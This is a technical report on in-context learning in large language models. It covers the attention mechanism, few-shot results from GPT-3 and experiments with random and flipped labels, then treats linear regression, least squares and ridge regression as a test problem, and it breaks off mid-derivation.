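# In-context learning in large language models, and linear regression as a way to study it

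## What in-context learning is

In-context learning is what a trained language model does when it picks up a task from examples in its prompt, the text that a user gives it, while the model itself stays unchanged. A prompt might read:

maison → house, chat → cat, chien → dog, pain →

Given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien → dog, pain →", a large language model will almost certainly continue with "bread". The three pairs are enough for it to do this, although the prompt contains no instruction and mentions neither French nor translation. If the pairs are instead maison → maisons, chat → chats and chien → chiens, the same model will most likely continue with "pains", the French plural. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) introduces the subject with a similar French prompt. Each solved pair is a context example, the final input ("pain")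 is the query, and the rule that links inputs to outputs is the task.

The older way to fit a language model to a task was fine-tuning, in which engineers collect thousands of labelled examples and train the model further on them, which changes the model. In-context learning needs only a few lines of text in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged, so nothing learned from one prompt carries over to the next.

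### How a fixed network can respond to its prompt

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output is a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a longer text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again.

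Pretraining sets the model's parameters. An optimisation procedure runs the model over a huge body of text, compares its probabilities with the token that follows, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. The error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. After pretraining, the parameters stay fixed regardless of the prompt.

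A model with frozen weights can take on a new task because the prompt is part of its input. For example, the formula f(a, b) = a·b never changes, but setting a = 3 gives a function that triples b, and setting a = 5 gives one that multiplies b by 5. The context examples play roughly the part of a, and the query plays the part of b.

In most large language models, the examples influence the query through attention, the central component of the transformer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced this network design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer represents each token and its position as a vector (a list of numbers), written e_j for token j. An attention layer updates e_j in four steps.

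1. The layer multiplies every token's vector by three matrices of parameters. This gives each token i a query vector q_i = W_Q e_i, a key vector k_i = W_K e_i and a value vector v_i = W_V e_i. (Every token has a query vector. It is not the same thing as the query at the end of a prompt.)
2. The layer compares token j with each token i by a dot product, s_i = q_j·k_i / √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key vector. The division keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. In a language model the layer skips all tokens after j, because those are the ones the model has to predict.
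3. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_m exp(s_m). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. The layer takes the weighted average of the value vectors, multiplies it by a further matrix P and adds the result to the token's old vector: e_j ← e_j + P Σ_i a_i v_i.

The addition in step 4, called the residual connection, lets a layer adjust the vector it receives instead of rebuilding it from scratch. Real layers run several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and then pass each token's vector separately through a small feed-forward network. A complete model applies L such layers in sequence and converts the last token's final vector into next-token probabilities. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that attention is the only part of the model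 that acts across the sequence. The tokens "house", "cat" and "dog" can therefore affect the answer for "pain" only through attention.

Much of the mathematical work on in-context learning concerns a simpler layer, linear attention, which leaves out the softmax:

e_j ← e_j + P Σ_i v_i (k_i·q_j)

Without the softmax, the scores 2, 1 and 0 are themselves the weights. Doubling the length of q_j then doubles the sum, whereas with the softmax it would change the weights to roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Without the softmax, we can also regroup the sum as Σ_i v_i (k_i·q_j) = (Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) q_j. If the sum runs over the context examples, the matrix in parentheses depends only on those examples, and it multiplies q_j as a temporary matrix of parameters would.

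Katharopoulos and colleagues regrouped the terms this way for speed. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, while the computation for a running total of the bracket grows only in proportion to the length. Their version still divides by a normalising term, which von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) also dropped in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. This let them compare the layer term by term with a known learning algorithm. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) reports that linear attention approximates softmax attention and is typically less accurate. A theorem about linear attention therefore needs separate support before anyone applies it to a commercial language model.

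The idea of temporary weights extends beyond the linear case. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) analysed a block made of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. They showed that the block gives the same output if the context is removed and the feed-forward weights are changed in a particular way. The context determines this change, which has low rank, meaning that a few pairs of vectors can specify it. The two computations are equivalent, but the model's stored parameters stay the same when it processes the context. Dherin and colleagues say only that the mechanism may help explain in-context learning.

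### GPT-3 and few-shot prompting

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named in-context learning and made it widely known in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested their model, OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, on dozens of tasks without fine-tuning. They compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction in plain language and no examples. A one-shot prompt adds one example. A few-shot prompt contains as many examples as fit into the model's context window of 2,048 tokens, usually between 10 and 100.

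For one artificial task, the researchers took 10,000 common English words and inserted a random punctuation mark or space between each pair of adjacent letters. GPT-3 had to restore the original word, turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession", for example. It got 8.26% right zero-shot, 45.4% with one example and 67.2% with 100. Its French-to-English translation also improved with more examples. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 21.2 zero-shot to 33.7 with one example and 39.2 with 64.

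Examples did not always help. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Brown and colleagues suggest that the model needed more than one example to recognise the fill-in-the-blank format. Much of the eventual gain came from that format, because the examples showed that the answer was a single word rather than any plausible continuation. GPT-3 stayed at chance level when judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it almost never restored words spelled backwards, however many examples it had.

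Larger models tended to benefit more from examples. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million parameters. On LAMBADA, fill-in-the-blank examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the size at which in-context learning first appeared at around 100 billion parameters, and adds that this threshold has kept falling as methods improved. The threshold was not sharp even in 2020, when the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, given examples in its prompt, beat the previous best result on LAMBADA, set by a 17-billion-parameter model.

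### Two senses of the term

Researchers use "in-context learning" in a narrow and a broad sense, and results about one need not hold for the other. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two. In the narrow sense, which it traces to the GPT-3 paper, the model learns a specific task from several examples in the prompt. In the broad sense, in-context learning is any fall in the loss as the context grows. Tokens late in a document are on average easier to predict than tokens near the start because more text precedes them. Olsson and colleagues measure this with a score, defined as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means the model gains more from context.

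Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue for the broad sense. They treat learning from input-output pairs as one small part of a range that also includes following instructions, playing a role, continuing a series of measurements and even working out what a pronoun refers to. For example, if a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, the earlier words determine what "it" refers to, and a model that predicts the rest of the text correctly has used its context. They suspect that few-shot learning develops from such ordinary linguistic skills. *Nested Learning* (2025) also adopts a general definition, not tied to transformers or next-token prediction.

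The broad sense covers everything a model does with its prompt, and the score can be calculated without choosing a task. But, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, it does not isolate any particular behaviour. A model could score well on novels by keeping track of the characters' names and still be unable to learn to unscramble words from examples in its prompt.

From here on, this report uses "in-context learning" in the narrow sense of a trained model using examples in its prompt to do a task, with no change to its parameters. Garg and colleagues use the same definition, as does recent work such as *When Context Sticks* (2026). This definition suits experiments because a researcher who chooses the task knows the right answer to the query.

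### Meta-learning

The GPT-3 paper presented in-context learning as part of meta-learning, which means training a system to learn new tasks quickly. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, date the first appearance of meta-learning to 1987 and describe it as two nested loops. The inner loop, which corresponds to in-context learning, learns a single task from that task's data. The outer loop adjusts the inner loop across many tasks so that it learns each one better. Formally, the outer loop looks for the settings ω that minimise E_T[Loss(D_T; ω)], the average error over tasks T that remains after the inner loop, run with settings ω, has processed the data D_T.

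The inner loop in this scheme doesn't have to change any parameters. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2001 experiment by Hochreiter and colleagues that closely resembles the later work on transformers. The experiment used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. At each step, the network received a new input x and the correct output for the previous x. Every training episode used a different function from the same family. After enough episodes, the researchers could freeze the weights and the network still got better at predicting a new function's outputs as it saw more examples, because the learning took place entirely in its internal state.

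Wang and colleagues applied the method to learning by trial and error. They trained a network on repeated choices between two options with unknown odds of a reward, then froze its weights and tested it on new pairs. It beat two standard general-purpose algorithms for the problem, but not the provably optimal one. The network had learned a procedure adapted to the family of tasks in its training episodes and different from the algorithm that trained it. This adaptation explains why the network performed well, but it is also a reason to expect worse performance when the tasks change.

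For a language model, pretraining is the outer loop and processing a single prompt is the inner loop. Unlike in Hochreiter's experiment, nobody arranges the pretraining text into a series of tasks. Brown et al. suppose that text contains such tasks anyway, because a passage sometimes repeats the same small task, as a glossary or a page of sums does. Garg et al. and von Oswald et al. deliberately arranged the tasks again, training transformers on prompts that each contain a new regression problem.

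### Does the prompt teach a task or select one?

Brown and colleagues meant their term to be neutral on whether the model, in the inner loop, learns a task from the examples or recognises one it learned in pretraining, and they expected the answer to vary by task. GPT-3 must have learned French in pretraining, where about 7% of the words were not in English, so the pairs in a translation prompt can do little more than indicate what the user wants. They thought it more likely that the model learned to unscramble words on the spot, because it could hardly do so zero-shot and such puzzles are rare in ordinary text, though they could not rule out that the training data contained some. The scores don't show which happened. A model that could already remove stray symbols from a word might also fail until an example showed which operation to apply, and a jump from 8% to 45% after a single example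 looks at least as much like recognition as like learning.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) give a theoretical argument for recognition in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They assume that pretraining text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, and prove that a model can then pick up these tasks efficiently from a prompt. They conclude that in this setting in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. But their proof covers only tasks already in the pretraining mixture, so it doesn't show what a model does with a task outside the mixture.

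The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) adds a third possibility between teaching and selecting, in which the model combines rules it knows in a way it has not seen before. For example, a robot that can sort objects by colour and can also follow a required order might learn from one demonstration to do both at once.

These cases are hard to tell apart in language models because nobody knows exactly which tasks a few hundred billion words of text contain. Researchers have changed the prompt, giving examples with wrong labels and checking whether the model's answers change. They can instead control pretraining by training a small model only on tasks made of random numbers, recording every task, and then giving the model a prompt whose rule is not among them. If the model still predicts the right output, it cannot have selected that rule from the ones it was trained on.

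## What language models take from the examples in a prompt

Most experiments that alter a prompt use classification tasks, where the output is one of a few fixed labels. In sentiment analysis, each example in the prompt pairs a film review with "positive" or "negative", and the model must label a new review. Researchers can keep the reviews and change only the labels, by choosing them at random, swapping "positive" and "negative" throughout, or replacing each with an unrelated word. If the model learns the task from the examples, random labels should greatly reduce its accuracy, swapped labels should reverse its answers, and unrelated but consistent labels should do little harm. If it only recognises the task as sentiment analysis and applies what it learned in pretraining, random and swapped labels should make little difference, but with unrelated labels it should have to guess.

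### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, on prompts whose examples had random labels. The tasks came from 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, and each prompt had 16 examples. Compared with correct labels, random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

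A random label is right half the time when there are two possible labels, so the researchers also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. With these prompts, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of having examples in multiple choice, but its score fell by nearly 10 points in classification. Some individual datasets also differed from the averages. On one set of financial sentences, GPT-J's score fell by almost 14 points with random labels.

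Other parts of the prompt mattered more. When the researchers replaced the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text, most of the models they tested lost 3 to 16 points. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input in the usual way. Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels did about as badly as prompts with no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that examples mainly convey which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format an answer. They argue that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels.

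### Flipped and meaningless labels

Flipped labels give a model a consistent rule that contradicts the usual one, which random labels do not. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped a growing share of the labels in six tasks, with 16 examples per label. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed fully flipped examples perfectly would get 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while the accuracy of small models barely changed. The GPT-3 models never fell below chance, so the examples could cancel their pretrained preference but not reverse it.

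The same researchers then replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of Google's PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters scored near chance, and the version with 540 billion scored well above it. Averaged over all the tasks, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when the labels had no meaning.

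Wei and colleagues attribute both abilities to scale. PaLM provides the cleanest evidence, because its three versions share the same training data. The OpenAI comparison is weaker, since the sizes of the later models are not public and even the largest GPT-3 behaved like a small model. Training evidently matters too. Instruction tuning, further training on tasks phrased as instructions, improved the smallest PaLM's score with meaningless labels by 9.6 points. But no instruction-tuned PaLM followed flipped labels often enough to score below chance, while the original PaLM scored as low as 31%. Instruction tuning does not always have this effect, because text-davinci-002 belongs to an instruction-tuned family and followed the flipped labels readily.

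### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, split the phenomenon into two abilities. Task recognition uses the inputs and the labels but not the way the prompt pairs them. In symbols, a model that only recognises tasks satisfies

p(y | x, {(x_i, y_i)}) = p(y | x, {x_i}, {y_i}),

where x is the query and the (x_i, y_i) are the examples. Shuffling the labels among the examples would not change its prediction. Task learning uses the pairs to acquire a mapping that the model did not meet in pretraining.

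The researchers used random labels to measure recognition alone. To measure learning alone, they removed every instruction and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. Even these replacements can carry associations, as the models linked "0" with negative sentiment, so the researchers reassigned them to the classes for each prompt. They ran both tests, and an ordinary one with correct labels, on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

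The smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with random labels and eight examples. Larger models and longer prompts hardly improved on this. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with 16 abstractly labeled examples as with 16 examples that had correct natural labels. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

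The two abilities are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A model that labels good reviews "1" and bad reviews "0" has learned a new code from the prompt, but it may have learned to tell good reviews from bad during pretraining. Pan and colleagues accept that task learning of this kind could be an advanced form of recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both abilities through pretraining in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. They found that the two compete, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

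### How labels can matter without changing the answers

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested models on a new distinction. The models had to identify who wrote each of a set of private messages between two of the researchers, which no model could have seen in pretraining. All but one of the models tested beat chance, and among the LLaMa-2 models the larger ones did better.

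They also repeated the random-label test on nine tasks, using LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and every number of examples that would fit in the prompt. They recorded both accuracy and the log probability the model gave the correct label. Random labels lowered this log probability almost every time the model could do the task at all. For the largest LLaMa-2 model, the drop was 0.51 on film reviews, 0.80 on news topics and 0.04 on recognising paraphrases.

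This is compatible with the small losses that Min and colleagues found, because accuracy depends only on which label has the highest probability. If random labels cut the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.57, its logarithm falls by 0.51, but the answer is still "positive" and accuracy doesn't change. Kossen and colleagues point to three other differences. Min and colleagues used 16 examples, and random labels do more harm in longer prompts. Only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters, and random labels affect larger models more. On some of their tasks, accuracy may have been close to chance even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower it much. Random labels also provide little evidence against what the model learned in pretraining, since with two labels, about half the examples support the usual rule and half support its reverse.

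In experiments by Kossen and colleagues, models given flipped labels followed the examples more often than chance, but remained less certain than with normal labels. For the largest LLaMa-2 model on news topics, entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread, was 1.00 higher with flipped labels than with normal ones. An even spread over the four topics would give an entropy of 1.39. Adding examples stopped narrowing the gap before the prompt was full. Instructions explaining that the labels were reversed helped at first, but made no difference once there were enough examples. The models learned the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" equally easily whichever class each stood for, more slowly than normal labels but faster than flipped ones.

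In a final test, the researchers changed the rule partway through the prompt. Some prompts gave normal labels and then an equal number of flipped ones, some did the reverse, and some alternated. An ordinary statistical fit would treat all three kinds of prompt alike, because they contain equal amounts of evidence for each rule. The models' predictions leaned towards the rule that the most recent examples followed.

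Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples in a prompt cannot fully overcome preferences from pretraining. However, they only tested prompts of up to a few thousand tokens, the most the models could take.

### Hundreds and thousands of examples

Later models have far larger context windows than GPT-3. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 accept up to 128,000 tokens, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025). In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues used large context windows to fit hundreds or thousands of examples in each prompt, and reported large gains over short prompts on a range of tasks. They also found that many examples can reduce biases from pretraining, according to *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024).

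One of their tests flipped the labels in financial sentiment analysis. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) repeated the test and found that a model learns the flip, but needs many more examples than to take on a persona. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), however, cites Agarwal and colleagues as finding that smaller models struggle to reverse a label's meaning even with hundreds of examples. Short prompts may therefore explain part of the plateau that Kossen and colleagues saw, but probably not all of it.

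*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) measured the gains from adding examples to the prompt on five classification datasets with between 6 and 151 labels. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 adapted to read 80,000 tokens, going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average. Some of this gain is unsurprising, because 10 examples can show at most 10 of 151 labels and a longer prompt covers more of them. On the dataset with 151 labels, two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, levelled off early, and part of their improvement came from producing fewer invalid labels.

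Bertsch and colleagues also tested whether the model needs to combine its examples. They let each example attend only to nearby examples, while the query could still attend to all of them. Accuracy hardly changed. They infer that the model mainly looks up relevant examples and copies from them, rather than working out a complex rule from the whole set.

### Order and format

The order of the examples in a short prompt can greatly affect accuracy. According to the survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024), Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that on some tasks, reordering the same examples could change accuracy from near-random to state-of-the-art. Choosing good examples is a separate problem. *Order Matters* (2025) measures the effect of order by permuting a fixed set of examples, and the effect of choice by changing the set under a fixed ordering rule.

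Longer prompts reduce the effect of example order but don't remove it. Bertsch and colleagues found that reshuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as reshuffling 10. But grouping the examples by label hurt performance more as the prompt grew. With 1,169 examples, it lowered a Llama-2 model's score by 25.7 points on the dataset with 151 labels.

The preference for recent examples also varies between models. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, replaced 28 of 32 film-review examples with less helpful ones. Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% when the four good examples came first, far from the query, and 72.9% when their positions were random, which fits the recency effect. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, with 92.8% when the good examples came first and 85.2% when they came last.

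When a prompt has only one example, the example's format can matter more than its content. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), most of the models tested did best on natural language inference when the single example had the label "entailment". On one dataset, a single example led Microsoft's Phi-4 to give nearly every query the same label.

### Newer models

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine tasks made of artificial symbols, which left little room for knowledge of ordinary language. One task was to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros. Another was to check whether a path through a graph visits every node once. Prompts contained up to 100 examples, and de Wynter mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned the task could score at most 95%.

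Average accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 examples. The best averages were 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string, 80% for counting zeros and 16% for calculating the balance left in a vending machine. With two examples and no description of the task, the models scored only 16% on counting zeros, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because answers in the wrong format counted as errors. The improvement with more examples therefore reflects learning the answer format as well as the task.

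The order of the examples made little difference in these tests, and a task description made of random words worked almost as well as a real one when the prompt contained many examples. GPT-4o did at least as well on average when every example had the negative label, though its results varied more. This result is hard to explain if the model was learning a decision rule from labelled data, but most of the prompts also described the task. Accuracy fell as the test inputs moved away from the distribution of the examples, and fell most with prompts for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the formal sense, but not robust. The study left out models trained to reason at length before answering, which de Wynter expects to do better but to have similar weaknesses.

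Qiu and colleagues tested more recent models, including Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5. They edited film-review examples to reverse the sentiment, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and corrected the labels to match. When all 32 examples were edited this way, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing examples with irrelevant facts reduced accuracy much less, so the drop was not simply a failure to identify the task. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected.

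Strong models also gain less from examples. On logic problems of medium difficulty, eight examples raised Llama-3.1-8B from 57.3% to 72.9%, but Gemma-4-31B only from 90.2% to 91.5%. On hard problems, Gemma-4-31B did slightly worse with examples than without.

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that changed labels still affect how models classify text. The researchers gave Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B political texts to classify, along with written definitions of the categories and the solved examples most similar to each text. On reports of political violence, swapping labels in the examples while leaving the definitions correct lowered Llama's score from 0.81 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers instead gave every definition a new label but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral scored about 0.02 against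 the new definitions. Relabelling the examples to match raised this to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. Even then, the models usually did worse than with the original labels, so the meanings they had learned for the labels in pretraining still had some influence.

A much simpler method explains most of the benefit of these examples. Mishra and colleagues took the most common label among the retrieved examples as the answer, without using the language model. On the two datasets where examples helped most, this method achieved 75% and 93% of Mistral's improvement on the test data.

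Evidence from other kinds of model is mixed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) includes state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text and do not need attention. All the models it tested, including some with under 1.5 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on text-understanding tasks, though models with attention gained most from extra examples. This is evidence against the idea that only very large models can follow flipped labels. By contrast, *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels of audio clips and found that audio-language models mostly use examples to identify the possible labels and the output format, as Min and colleagues had found for text. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, take the middle position that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to an independent symbolic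 algorithm.

### The facts to explain

An account of in-context learning in language models has to fit the following findings.

- Examples tell a model which labels are possible, what inputs look like and how to format an answer. Much of this benefit survives when the labels are wrong, even in small models.
- Models also use the pairing of inputs and labels, generally more so when they are larger and have more examples. They can learn a distinction that was not in their pretraining data.
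- The pretrained meanings of labels continue to influence predictions. Models need more examples to learn flipped labels than normal ones, and are less certain when they follow them.
- Accuracy can keep rising up to hundreds or thousands of examples, especially when there are many labels. Strong models level off sooner on easy tasks.
- The order of examples can change the answer. Random reordering matters less in long prompts, but grouping examples by label matters more.
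- On some text tasks, a vote among the most similar examples accounts for most of the gain.
- Correct examples can lower accuracy when they differ from the query in style or distribution. The largest models of 2026 resist this much better than small ones.

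## Linear regression as a test problem

Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch on tasks built from random numbers know every task in its training data. If the tasks are linear regression problems, which means fitting a linear rule to data, they also know the best prediction any method could make from the same examples.

### The set-up

Each task is a linear function y = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The input x is a list of d numbers, the output y is one number, and the weight vector w holds the d coefficients that define the task. A program builds each training prompt as follows.

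1. It draws the coefficients of w at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ².
2. It draws n + 1 inputs, usually with every coordinate normal with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. It computes the outputs y_i = w·x_i + ε_i, where ε_i is random noise with variance σ². Many studies leave out the noise, so that σ² = 0.
4. It strings the pairs together as x₁, y₁, …, x_n, y_n, x_query and withholds the last output.

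The prompt consists of numbers, not words. Garg and colleagues pad each output with zeros so that it is as long as an input. A trained linear map then converts the inputs and outputs into vectors of the size the transformer uses, and another converts the transformer's final vector into a single number, the prediction. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) use vectors with d + 1 entries, one for the output and d for the input.

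The model makes a prediction at every input in the prompt, so a single prompt trains it on every number of examples from 0 to n. Training minimises the average of the squared errors

(M(x₁, y₁, …, x_i, y_i, x_{i+1}) − y_{i+1})², for i = 0, …, n,

where M is the model's output. Each training step uses new prompts with new weight vectors. The researchers then freeze the parameters and test the model on tasks it has never met. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, uses a variant with one input coordinate and an intercept, in which the model has to reproduce the least-squares prediction instead of the true output.

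The rest of this report uses a small example with d = 2 and w = (2, −1). The prompt has two context examples without noise: input (1, 0) with output 2, and input (1, 1) with output 1. The query is (0, 1), and the true answer is 2·0 − 1·1 = −1.

### Least squares

Least squares picks the weight vector ŵ that minimises Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i)². If X is the design matrix, whose rows are the inputs of the context examples, and y is the list of their outputs, the solution is

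ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

whenever the inverse exists. For the running example,

XᵀX = [2 1; 1 1], (XᵀX)⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2], Xᵀy = (3, 1),

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. This gives ŵ = (3 − 1, −3 + 2) = (2, −1), and the prediction for the query (0, 1) is −1, as it should be. The same result follows by elimination: the first example shows that w₁ = 2, and the second that w₁ + w₂ = 1.

With fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit perfectly. After the first example alone, (2, 0), (2, −1) and (2, 50) all give the right output. Least squares then uses the shortest one, (2, 0), and predicts 0 for the query. In general, the shortest fit keeps the part of w that lies in the directions of the inputs and sets the rest to zero. If the inputs are standard normal and there is no noise, that part accounts on average for n/d of the squared length of w after n examples. The error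 is therefore 1 − n/d times the error from always predicting 0, and it falls linearly to zero at n = d.

### Ridge regression and the best possible prediction

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the length of w. It minimises Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i)² + λ‖w‖², and its solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. A larger λ pulls the coefficients closer to zero. With the right λ, ridge regression is the Bayes-optimal predictor for the tasks described above.

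To see why, suppose that the prompt's inputs and outputs are known. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a weight vector w is proportional to the density of the outputs given w, times the density of w before any example:

exp(−‖y − Xw‖² / 2σ²) · exp(−‖w‖² / 2τ²).

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² gives ‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖², which is the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². The ridge solution is therefore the most probable weight vector. Because the density is normal, this vector is also its mean, so the ridge prediction for a new input is the mean answer. The mean answer minimizes expected squared error, because the expected squared error of any prediction p equals the variance of the true answer plus the squared distance between p and the mean answer. No other method, linear or not, has a lower average squared error on these tasks.

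The penalty σ²/τ² is the noise variance divided by the variance of the coefficients before any examples are seen (the prior variance). Noisier outputs require more shrinkage. As the noise goes to zero, so does the penalty, and ridge regression approaches the least-squares solution with the smallest norm.

Least squares is optimal in a different sense. Mourtada (2019) proves in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that when the true rule is linear, no method has a smaller worst-case expected error over all possible w, unless the inputs are so degenerate that the worst case is infinite for every method. This is the relevant guarantee for a statistician who knows nothing about w. A transformer trained on millions of prompts, however, can learn from them how large the coefficients and the noise tend to be. If training works well, its predictions should approach those of ridge regression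 with λ = σ²/τ², even though it is never given λ.

### Uses and limits of the test

Because the best prediction is known, a model's error can be compared with the lowest possible error. On noise-free tasks in 20 dimensions, the lowest possible average error after 10 examples is 0.5, so no model can do better on average, even though an error of 0.5 could look like poor learning. Nobody can calculate the lowest possible error for a set of film reviews.

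Regression also has many well-understood methods of solution, which is why Akyürek and colleagues call it an ideal test-bed. The methods often disagree about the query, as they do in the running example:

| Method | Estimated w | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (2, −1) | −1 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 0.1 | (1.76, −0.69) | −0.69 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Averaging the products y_i x_i | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
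| Copying the output of the nearest input | none | 1 |

A researcher can run each method on thousands of prompts and see which one the transformer's predictions match. Akyürek and colleagues measure the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and each method's. They also fit a linear function to the transformer's predictions on many queries, which recovers the weight vector implied by those predictions.

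Different computations can produce the same predictions. Inverting XᵀX and taking many small steps downhill on the squared error, for example, can end at the same ŵ. The difference matters for a transformer because, as Hagiwara points out, an inverse requires division, while attention mainly multiplies and adds. To tell such procedures apart, researchers have to stop the computation early or look inside the network. Regression also suits this work because the mathematics stays manageable. Some 2026 studies still use the problem. *Context Collapse*, for instance, uses it as a controlled setting that permits exact analysis (*Context Collapse*, 2026).

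The test leaves out much of what a language model has to do. The transformer receives the numbers as vectors, so it need not interpret discrete tokens. Inputs and outputs alternate at fixed positions, and every prompt contains one task of a known kind, while ordinary text mixes tasks and does not mark where each begins or ends. The outputs also have no prior meaning, whereas the word "positive" keeps its usual meaning even when a prompt flips the labels. The training objective also directly rewards in-context learning. Garg and colleagues say it is still an open question how far large language models use their examples in such an elaborate way.

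### Fixed and random design

The error of least squares depends on whether the calculation treats the inputs as random. In a fixed design, the inputs are constants and only the noise in the outputs varies. *Fixed and Random Covariance Regression Analyses* (2025) calls this assumption reasonable when someone constructs the inputs, as in a designed experiment. In a random design, the inputs are also drawn at random.

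Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, show that the usual fixed-design analysis makes two assumptions. It treats the example inputs as constants, and it evaluates predictions at those same inputs, with fresh noise in the outputs. They consider the second assumption the critical one to drop when the aim is to predict. That assumption still suits some problems, such as removing noise from an image, where the pixel positions are fixed and only the values at those positions matter (*High-Dimensional Statistics*, 2023).

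For a given X, the error in the weights is ŵ − w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε, where ε is the list of noise terms. The expected squared error of the prediction at an input x, measured against the noise-free value w·x, is then σ² xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. Averaged over the n given inputs, this comes to

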